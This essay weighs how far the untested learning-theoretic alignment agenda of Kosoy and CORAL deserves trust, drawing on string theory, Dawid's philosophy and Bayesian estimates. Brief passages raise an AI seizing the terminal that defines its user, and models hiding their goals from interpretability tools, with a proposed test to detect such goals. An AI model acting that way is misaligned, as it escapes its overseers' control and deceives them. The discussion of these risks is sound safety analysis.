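In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016) observes that scientists have always trusted some theories before testing them. Einstein, for example, trusted general relativity before anyone had seen the Sun bend starlight.

Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. It immediately explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) a century that Newton's theory couldn't account for. It also predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. During an eclipse in 1919, British astronomers measured 1.98 arcseconds at one site and 1.61 at another. They discounted a third result, of about 0.9, because the images were blurred.

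In 1911, Einstein predicted that the sun would bend starlight by half as much as his final theory implied. German astronomers travelled to Russia to check this during the eclipse of 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned them. A good measurement would have contradicted Einstein. He corrected the figure in 1915 by finishing the theory, which supports Kosoy's view that theorists can make progress without new data.

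The other two predictions took longer to confirm. Peter Higgs and several others proposed in 1964 how some particles could get their mass, and physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and detectors in the United States first picked one up in 2015.

| Prediction | Wait | What already supported the theory | What would have counted against it |
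|---|---|---|---|
| Bending of starlight | 4 years | Mercury's orbit | No bending, or only half as much |
| Higgs boson | 48 years | W and Z particles, found in 1983 near the predicted masses | Neither the boson nor a substitute at energies CERN could reach |
| Gravitational waves | 99 years | Mercury, starlight and, from the 1970s, a pair of stars spiralling together at the predicted rate | No waves in a detector sensitive enough to find them |

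Even during the longest waits for experiments, physicists had theories that agreed with known data, and they could name a measurement that would refute those theories. Kosoy's theory hasn't yet explained a known anomaly the way general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. The nearest candidate may be the way people bet on an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many prefer to bet on red, whose odds they know, and no single set of probabilities explains their choices across several such bets. The maximin rule explains them, but economists had worked that out by 1989, long before infra-Bayesianism.

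The table also contains only successes, so someone who judged untested theories by it alone would be far too optimistic. *Defend the integrity of physics* (Ellis and Silk, 2014) lists some attractive theories that turned out to be wrong, including Fred Hoyle's steady-state universe and SU(5), a scheme meant to unify three of the four fundamental forces.

### Decades of string theory

String theory began as a theory of protons, neutrons and similar particles. It was wrong about them, but physicists then noticed that it contained gravity, as a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking recalled. It replaces point-like particles with tiny strings that vibrate in extra dimensions, which are too small for any foreseeable collider to detect.

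By the mid-1980s, many physicists expected string theory to become a theory of everything. According to Rovelli, they hoped to calculate all the constants of particle physics from first principles and explain why matter particles come in three families. None of this has happened. String theorists also expected black holes at CERN, changes in the law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, and a set of partner particles at fairly low energies, but experimenters have found none of these.

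These failures haven't refuted string theory because it is so flexible. Ellis and Silk note that if the partner particles don't appear, the theory's supporters can always say the particles are too heavy for today's colliders. The extra dimensions can also curl up in perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each with its own particles and forces. The mathematician Peter Woit, whom *Data vs theory* quotes, thinks this probably destroys any hope of predictions. If only one version in 10²⁰⁰ agreed with everything physicists have measured so far, 10³⁰⁰ versions would remain. If a new measurement had 10 billion possible results, there would be about 10²⁹⁰ versions for each result.

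Woit told Nautilus, in *Is It Time to Embrace Unverified Theories*, that a theory can fail by predicting something wrong or by becoming an empty idea that predicts nothing. His *Not Even Wrong* and Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics*, both published in 2006, brought these criticisms to a wide audience. Smolin also complained that string theorists had taken so many of the jobs that few young physicists could work on anything else without risking their careers.

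Ellis and Silk propose asking a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to abandon it. If there is none, they say, the theory isn't scientific. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* points out that this test would disqualify most of the leading theories of the previous 40 years.

In a discussion of Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), which defends mathematical research on agents, one commenter compared the field to string theory. The commenter wrote that both fields have put their subjects beyond testing, because string theorists study energies that no experiment can reach and agent theorists study idealised superintelligent systems. A defender replied that the aim was to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter asked for examples, and took their continued absence as a reason to doubt that the idealised models were relevant.

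The criticism fits one part of Kosoy's agenda very well. Her claim that deep networks have vanishing regret depends on a prior that nobody has specified. If the claim failed a test, she could choose a different prior, much as a string theorist can choose a different way to curl up the extra dimensions.

In other ways, the comparison is unfair to the learning-theoretic agenda. String theorists lack direct tests largely because the energies they need may be nearly a million billion times higher than CERN can reach. Part-time students could build a small infra-Bayesian agent in 2026, so cost is a much weaker excuse for the agenda's lack of experiments, but it is also a much smaller obstacle to running them. The agenda has also had far less work. Two people working full time since 2018 would have put in about 16 years of work, as much as 16 string theorists do in one year. String theory has also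 been criticized for taking jobs from other approaches, which doesn't apply to CORAL.

### Support without experiments

The philosopher Richard Dawid has made the most careful case for trusting a theory before anyone can test it. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017), he asks how likely a theory is to be viable, which means that it agrees with all the data anyone could collect within some range, such as all energies up to a given limit. Evidence confirms a theory, in his Bayesian sense, if it makes the theory more likely to be viable, even slightly. The evidence is usually something the theory predicts, but Dawid thinks that three facts about the research itself can also count:

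1. Scientists have searched hard for an alternative and found none.
2. Similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed when tested.
3. The theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

All three facts support the idea that very few theories could fit the data. If so, the one scientists have found is more likely to be right. It is least obvious how the third fact supports this idea. Suppose a field has ten problems. If only one theory is possible, it must solve all ten, but if thousands are possible, a theory designed for one problem will probably solve only that one.

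Dawid admits that each argument is weak alone. Scientists may have found no alternative because they weren't clever or diligent enough. Let y be the chance, before the search, that no good alternative exists, and m the chance that the searchers would miss one that does. After a failed search, the chance that none exists is

y / (y + (1 − y)m).

Suppose y is 20%. If the search was so thorough that m is only 10%, the chance rises to 71%. If m is 90%, the chance rises to just 22%.

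A record of success would strengthen the first argument, because scientists who routinely missed the right theory wouldn't have had so many theories confirmed. Dawid therefore requires at least two of the arguments together, and *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) repeats this rule. He thinks string theory needs all three. He says that no theory in any science has ever been conclusively established this way.

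### Dawid's arguments applied to the agenda

Very few people have looked for an alternative to infra-Bayesianism, so the agenda is close to the case where m is 90%. Matolcsi thought a newcomer starting from scratch had a real chance of getting stronger results sooner. Other researchers have already begun work on alternatives. Kosoy told Petillo that Scott Garrabrant was developing a new kind of imprecise probability. She also said that Caspar Oesterheld and Abram Demski had a new type of guarantee for agents that make decisions in a way that resembles a prediction market.

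Rovelli's more general objection to arguments of this kind is that any theory has no alternatives if one makes the right assumptions. String theorists call their theory the only game in town, and supporters of a rival, loop quantum gravity, say the same about theirs. Kosoy assumes that a mathematical theory of reinforcement learning is the best hope of guaranteeing alignment. People who share that assumption have few alternatives to her agenda, but many of her critics don't share it.

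The second argument depends on the record of similar theories, and it is hard to say which theories are similar. If cryptography counts, the record is fairly good, although cryptographers had attackers to find their mistakes. If only mathematical theories of ideal agents count, there is almost no record. AIXI is more than 20 years old and nobody can run it. Appel and Kosoy got the idea for their market of hypotheses from logical induction, but that isn't a successful test of either theory. Choosing earlier theories for comparison is a problem in physics too. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls it awkward to treat general relativity as a theory that physicists first accepted for lack of alternatives. General relativity had a rival in 1915, Gunnar Nordström's theory, which predicted that the Sun wouldn't bend starlight.

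The agenda does best on the third argument. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesian physicalism partly to make sense of Occam's razor for an agent inside the universe it studies, and Matolcsi counted it in the theory's favour that it also suggested how an AI's values could survive a change in its picture of the world. But Dawid warns that two problems may be connected whatever theory one uses, and that seems likely here. Both problems become easier once one can identify which computations the universe is running, so a quite different theory that made this possible might help with both.

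Kosoy told Petillo that she arrived at infra-Bayesianism by thinking about a line of research that began with puzzles like Newcomb's problem, so the theory's ability to handle them isn't another unexpected success. A better candidate is quantum mechanics, which is a long way from AI alignment. She said that her collaborator Gergely Szucs was using infra-Bayesian physicalism to develop a new interpretation of it, with some really interesting results. But a new interpretation usually predicts the same measurements as the old ones, so physicists may never agree that it has explained anything. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) also notes that Dawid himself lists ways a theory could have unexpected explanatory power without being viable.

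The regret theorems of 2024 and 2025 may not count as a fourth kind of support. Dawid doubts a similar argument in physics, that a theory is more credible if it leads to new mathematics, because a description of an imaginary world could lead to just as much. In 1867, Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in an invisible fluid, and Peter Guthrie Tait began to classify knots in the hope of explaining the chemical elements. Atoms turned out not to be knots, but Tait's tables became part of the foundation of knot theory, which mathematicians still study.

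By Dawid's standards, the agenda has part of one argument and very little of the other two. He says this kind of support becomes significant only if experiments have confirmed something else in the same field, and theories of ideal agents have no such confirmation. So although Dawid takes untested theories unusually seriously, his standards give a funder little reason to raise their estimate. They also give little reason to lower it, because a few people searching briefly were unlikely to find a rival whether or not one existed.

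Many physicists think Dawid is already too generous. Ellis and Silk accuse him of changing the standards for judging theories, and object that conclusions that follow from mathematics need not apply to the real world. Rovelli accepts that arguments like Dawid's help scientists decide what to work on, but thinks Dawid fails to distinguish promising theories from reliable ones. He writes that people trust their lives to Newton's mechanics every day, but no sensible person would trust their life to a prediction of string theory. This objection matters a great deal for alignment, because people would have to trust their lives to the finished theory.

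Medicine shows how to reconcile the two views. Dawid says that medical researchers may assess an untested idea only to decide whether to pursue it. Rovelli credits the success of Western medicine largely to using statistics to check whether remedies work. A funder can reasonably pay for early research on a drug because the idea behind it is plausible, but doctors shouldn't prescribe the drug on that basis.

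### Designing part of the world

Kosoy was contrasting her subject with physics when she told Petillo that theorists can study algorithms without data. Physicists who lack data can't produce it by thinking. *Agent foundations* makes a similar point about agents in general, whose nature doesn't depend on what they are made of. But Altair adds that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, and they can't settle that just by proving theorems about the objects they have.

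A physical theory also has to describe the world as it is. If starlight hadn't bent near the Sun in 1919, Einstein would have had to revise his theory. Kosoy's theory is partly about how to build machines that don't exist yet, so if today's neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions of a safety theorem, engineers could try to build a system that does. We don't need an experiment to check that IUCB picks the most optimistic hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, because a programmer would write it to do that. A mismatch with today's networks would therefore make the theory less useful to the companies that train them, but it wouldn't show that the design was bad.

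Engineers can't redesign the rest of the world in this way. A theorem may assume that one of the agent's models is always true, or that no action leads to an irreversible disaster, and either assumption may be false. An alignment protocol also needs assumptions about its users. Kosoy told Petillo that simpler methods of inferring people's values treat them as perfect planners who know everything about their surroundings. Physicalist Superimitation, the forerunner of COSI, instead treats them as agents who learn as they go, sometimes imperfectly. Psychologists could start checking this claim about people before anyone builds the AI.

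## What the lack of tests shows, and which results would change the estimate

Kosoy and her collaborators have so far found their errors almost entirely by doing more mathematics. Cryptographers, by contrast, found many of their worst errors when someone broke a scheme, and a good measurement in 1914 would have shown that Einstein's first figure for the bending of starlight was wrong.

Research without experiments can work well. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy conjectured that if the same behaviour is ideal for two different goals, the goals must be essentially equivalent. Her alignment protocol has to infer what people want from what they do, so it depends on something like this being true. She later added a note that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might hold. Finding this out took only some theorists' time.

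A proof can't show whether a definition fits real people or real networks, and the agenda has little feedback besides proofs. Few outsiders are trying to break the protocol, which isn't yet precise enough to attack the way people attacked TLS. Nobody seems to have checked its assumptions against measurements of people or trained networks. The one published simulation, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), tested the agent only in worlds that fitted its beliefs.

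Kosoy calls a method fragile if it works only when people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, and robust if it works even when a single failure would be unacceptable. She wants a robust method for a very powerful AI. But researchers could use fragile methods to develop the theory while it is still on paper.

### How much work a decade represents

Critics who say that the agenda has gone a decade without a serious test are counting calendar years, which suggests much more work than researchers have done. The table gives rough lower and upper estimates of the actual work in researcher-years (one person working full time for a year).

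| Who | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, partly in her free time, 2016–2018 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kosoy since 2018 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Appel since 2020 | 3 | 6 |
| Gergely Szucs and other collaborators | 1 | 3 |
| Fellows on short programmes | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 21 |

The dates are fairly well known, but the share of each year that people spent on the agenda is a guess. Kosoy describes CORAL as a team of two. She is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, but she says her doctoral research and her work for CORAL are the same, so the table doesn't subtract any time for the doctorate. Three researcher-years of fellowships would be about ten stays as long as Matolcsi's. Some of those fellows produced their own results. For example, Hanna Gabor wrote about how several infra-Bayesian agents might bargain, which Kosoy called the most promising approach to problems with more than one agent.

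A team of ten could do 12 to 21 researcher-years of work in one or two years. At CORAL's recent cost of about $200,000 per person per year, that work would have cost $2.4 million to $4.2 million, though the actual figure is probably lower because the early years cost less. Few people would expect a team of ten to develop and test an alignment protocol from scratch in two years.

Five students could run a toy test by each giving a third of their time for three months. That adds up to five months of work, or about 2% to 3.5% of the total in the table.

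### Two theories to compare

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s, is an example of a theory of learning whose main quantity researchers can now measure. That quantity, the learning coefficient, describes how fast the set of good settings for a model shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its error is a² + b². The settings with an error below ε form a disc of area πε, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller. Now suppose the error is only a², and b can take any value between 0 and 1. The settings with an error below ε then form a strip of width 2√ε, so the same change in ε makes the area only ten times smaller. The learning coefficient is the exponent of ε in the area, which is 1 for the first model and 1/2 for the second. Because b doesn't affect the error,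 the second model is effectively as simple as a model with one parameter.

Researchers have estimated a local version of this coefficient in small language models and found that it changes as the models learn new skills during training. This work came about 25 years after Watanabe's first results, mainly because language models didn't exist earlier. He and others had tested the theory on much smaller models long before. As of 2026, the theory still can't be used to determine whether a model is aligned, because measuring a model's complexity doesn't show what it is trying to do. However, the theory's claims about networks are specific enough that experiments could disprove them.

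A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thought the agenda and singular learning theory could help each other. The most promising connection is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations when several fit the data. A prior is one way to describe this bias, so singular learning theory might supply the prior that Kosoy's claim about regret in deep networks still lacks.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, had a very different history. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Imaginary traders buy and sell bets on the statements, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader who computes reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if nobody can quickly find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of a bet that some distant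 digit is a 7 should settle near 10%, because otherwise a trader could profit from many such bets.

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and ten years later nobody seems to have built a practical system on it. But it has led to more mathematics, including the market of hypotheses that Appel and Kosoy used for their regret bounds. Kosoy thinks this work finally sketches a unified picture of logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. So a theory can go untested for a decade and still be a real mathematical advance, but this history doesn't show whether logical induction has brought anyone closer to aligning an AI.

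### A calculation with Bayes' rule

The figures below are illustrative estimates of how much the lack of tests should lower our confidence that the agenda is making real progress, meaning that it is on course to produce a theory that could justify an alignment protocol. A major test is an experiment that the theory passed but could have failed, such as one that confirmed its prediction about trained networks. The 2026 simulations don't count, because the students could work out beforehand what the agent ought to do.

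Suppose we start with a 20% chance that the agenda is making real progress. If it isn't, there is a 95% chance that it would have passed no major test by now. Write L for the chance that it would have passed none even though it *was* making progress. Bayes' rule gives

chance of real progress, given no major test = 0.2L / (0.2L + 0.8 × 0.95).

If L is 70%, this is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.76), or about 16%. If L is 20%, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76), or 5%. The table's last column shows what we should have concluded if a major test had succeeded.

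| L | Chance of real progress, given no major test | Chance of real progress, given one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 16% | 60% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

Two people who disagree only about L can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the missing experiments. Someone who thinks a healthy research programme tests its ideas early will choose a low value for L. Kosoy's plan raises L because it postpones most tests until the theory is well developed. If she follows the plan, we should expect few tests whether or not the theory is good.

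This protects the agenda from one criticism but makes it harder for a funder to learn anything. When L is 95%, no value in the first column is below the starting estimate, and no value in the second is above it.

The right value also depends on the kind of test. Nobody would have tried an alignment protocol on a capable system by now in either case, so the absence of protocol tests is almost no evidence. The absence of toy tests is also weak evidence, because a group with a hopeless theory could still program a small agent and show it doing well in a world made for it. It is better evidence of how the group has spent its time. The absence of model tests is more informative, because running a model test requires a definite prediction from the theorists, and a theory that is progressing is more likely to produce such a prediction.

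A value of L between 70% and 90% seems reasonable, because the agenda has had 12 to 21 researcher-years of work and its plan starts from ideal agents. The missing tests then lower the estimate only slightly, from 20% to between 16% and 19%. Critics who put the chance much lower need other reasons, such as Matolcsi's doubt that the first dangerous AI will resemble any ideal agent, and those reasons belong in the starting estimate.

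The theorems count as evidence too. Kosoy's method is to start with plausible assumptions and try to build a theory. In Kosoy's view, a theory's richness, fit with other knowledge, explanatory power and practical usefulness are each evidence that it is on the right track. If an agenda that is making real progress is twice as likely to produce regret bounds like those of 2024 and 2025 as one that isn't, the bounds would raise the estimate from 16% to about 27%, more than making up for the missing tests. A critic could answer that good mathematicians prove good theorems about any framework they work on, in which case the bounds would barely change the estimate.

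### What Kosoy wants before anyone builds COSI

The most demanding tests anyone has proposed concern computational superimitation (COSI), which grew out of Physicalist Superimitation. In superimitation, an AI is given another agent's way of behaving and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively than the agent does. Ordinary imitation would only reproduce the agent's behavior, including its mistakes.

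In rough outline, the AI in Kosoy's 2023 version considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it works out which computations the universe is running and which of those are agents. If it finds exactly one user among the agents, it infers that user's goals. Otherwise, it discards the hypothesis. It then chooses the policy that best serves the inferred goals on average across the remaining hypotheses.

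Kosoy proposes identifying agents by measuring how much of a program's complexity helps it achieve some goal. This is meant to exclude the trivial goal of behaving exactly as the program does. To identify the user, she imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who can see everything it outputs while it watches them through a camera. No other agent should have such a close two-way connection with the AI at startup. The AI serves only the goals the person had before the AI began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing the person.

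*the hard core of alignment is robustifying rl* doubts that anyone can specify the right person so precisely. If the designers define the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, for example, the AI might seize the terminal and become its own user. Kosoy tries to avoid this kind of failure by using the AI's early history. But the post warns more broadly that people could reason their way to a definition without ever noticing the philosophical confusion in it. It also says that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and expresses hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide by themselves that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence.

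Kosoy replied in 2026, for herself and CORAL, that she does hope to build a superintelligence based on COSI or something that develops from it, but only under four conditions:

1. The theory is much more developed than it is now.
2. Researchers have extensively validated the assumptions in theory. They would reduce them to a simple core, study what follows from them, and connect them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
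3. Researchers have also validated the assumptions in practice, by building scaled-down models and studying them with interpretability tools that come out of the theory.
4. There is no time for still stronger validation, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree to a pause.

She wrote that CORAL wants criticism from other researchers and would support a global moratorium that also applied to CORAL. But without one, CORAL doesn't promise to wait for a worldwide academic consensus, which she thinks will never come.

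The third condition would give the agenda the experiments that its critics ask for. But the theory would supply both the claim and the tools for checking it, so if the theory leaves out some way that a model can hide its goals, the tools may miss it too. Researchers could reduce this risk by training some small models to have hidden goals and checking whether a team that hasn't been told which models these are can find them with the tools. If the tools missed the hidden goals, nobody should rely on them for a larger system.

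None of the four conditions is quantified. CORAL would presumably decide when the theory was developed enough, and under the fourth condition it would have to decide in an emergency. Kosoy's 2023 plan is easier for outsiders to track. It takes the protocol from an informal description to a rigorous mathematical model with unrealistic assumptions, and then to a model that people could implement at least if all other AI development stopped for a century. In 2023 the protocol was still informal. Anyone could check whether the group had published the first rigorous model, and hostile readers could look for flaws in it before anyone built anything.

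### A theory of deep learning

Kosoy also thought a pretty good theory of deep learning was more likely than not within a decade, according to a comparison of her views with Yudkowsky's that apparently dates from the early 2020s. Others could help fulfil this forecast.

The forecast looks better now than it did when she made it. *Quick Paper Review* discusses a paper that argues such a theory is emerging under the name "learning mechanics". According to *thoughts on learning mechanics*, the term refers to a theory that describes important properties of a network's training, internal representations, final weights and performance. Part of the evidence is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly and learn things that may carry over to large ones.

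In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a sceptic of the field concedes that at least one tradition has built on its own results and made falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. That tradition includes mean-field theory, which studies networks so wide that differences between individual neurons average out. But the sceptic still considers some experimental results damning for older approaches that try to bound a network's errors on new data.

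Those older approaches belong to statistical learning theory, which Kosoy builds on, but the successful predictions came from people who started with the networks themselves. So her forecast could come true without helping her agenda much, unless someone connects the new theory to agents that have goals.

### Matolcsi's three questions

In 2023, Matolcsi hoped that someone would write a follow-up to his review within a year or two, and he listed what it should cover. He wanted to know whether the agenda had more results that felt like satisfactory answers to the problems agents face when they are part of the world they study, and whether anyone understood performance guarantees in general environments better than he had been able to explain. He also asked for an alternative to infra-Bayesian physicalism without the monotonicity principle, or an extremely compelling argument that the principle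 was harmless.

The last question has the clearest answer, because Kosoy removed the principle. The answer to the second is a partial yes. The new regret bounds are guarantees, but they cover only restricted classes of environment and don't settle what an agent might do after unexpected good luck, as in the hot stove example.

Kosoy's best new evidence on the first question may be a decision theory she presented at a conference in 2025. In one of her examples, the agent chooses among three buttons after Omega, the reliable predictor, flips a coin and shows it the result. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise.

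An agent should press A for both results and collect $4. But an agent that uses causal or evidential decision theory first estimates what it would have done in the other case. If it thinks it would have been equally likely to press A or B there, each is worth $2 now, so it presses C. It presses A only if it is more than 75% sure that it would have pressed A in the other case too. Functional decision theory, which treats the choice as one policy for both cases, gets the full $4, but nobody knows how to define all the hypothetical situations it relies on. Kosoy states a theorem that her theory makes the same recommendations as functional decision theory in a wide class of problems, including this one, once the agent plays often enough. She also says her theory is consistent with learning.

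This game would make a good toy test of how quickly an infra-Bayesian agent learns to collect the $4. If the agent needed millions of rounds to learn a game with three buttons, the theorem would still be true but less interesting as an account of intelligence.

### Which results would matter most

| Milestone | Who named it | Kind of test | What failure would show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
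| A theory developed enough to support COSI | Kosoy | Proof | The theory may be unable to say what alignment is | Far off; the protocol was still informal in 2023 |
| COSI's assumptions validated in theory | Kosoy | Proof, and comparison with other sciences | The protocol may misread what people want | Early; one conjecture about inferring goals was false as stated |
| COSI's assumptions validated in scaled-down models | Kosoy | Model test, then a small protocol test | Real systems don't meet the assumptions | No published attempt known |
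| A pretty good theory of deep learning within a decade | Kosoy | Measurements on trained networks | A theory combining agents and networks is further away | Partial, mostly through other people's work |
| Satisfactory answers about agents inside their world | Matolcsi | Proof | The framework produces definitions faster than answers | Partial |
| Better guarantees in general environments | Matolcsi | Proof | Infra-Bayesianism improves little on classical theory | Partial; good bounds for restricted classes |
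| Physicalism without the monotonicity principle | Matolcsi | Proof | An AI based on the theory might ignore suffering | Done in 2025, but not yet connected to learning theory |

The agenda has made the most progress on the milestones that theorists can reach by themselves, as one would expect from the plan. Another proof would therefore change the estimate less than a successful test on scaled-down models. If an agenda making real progress is ten times as likely to pass such a test as one that isn't, passing it would raise a 16% chance of real progress to about 65%.

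A failure would lower the estimate only if, before training began, the theorists had named the prior, the network size and the result that would contradict them.

### A theory without a deadline

An obvious objection to these milestones is that almost none has a date. Without deadlines the theory can't fail, because its supporters can answer any request for results by saying that it isn't finished.

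Suppose that an agenda making real progress has a 5% chance each year of passing its first major test, while one that isn't has a 1% chance. If we start with a 20% estimate that the agenda is making real progress, Bayes' rule lowers it to 15% after eight years without passing a major test, 11% after 16 years and 7% after 30. But if the tests can't begin until the theory is ready, and nobody says when that will be, the estimate stays at 20% however many years pass, so the lack of tests can never count against the agenda.

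Parts of the theory can still fail, as the false conjecture and the monotonicity principle did. Kosoy repaired the monotonicity principle and may repair the conjecture. A critic could reasonably reply that if researchers can repair any part that fails, they never have to give up the whole programme. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the group had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the entire endeavour, but she didn't describe what such an obstacle would be.

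Her best reply to the demand for a deadline is that one already exists, because other people are building powerful AI. Her plan leaves the results most useful for building agents until last. But she has written that unless the campaign for a pause is hugely successful, theorists may have to make their work "applicable quite soon" and do more of it in parallel. If she follows this advice, L should start to fall, and the lack of tests will count more heavily against the agenda.

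Kosoy ended her 2023 status report with "See you all in 2028". If the next report is due then, a group of two will have put in about four more researcher-years by that time. That should be enough to publish a rigorous first model of COSI, or one falsifiable prediction about small networks.
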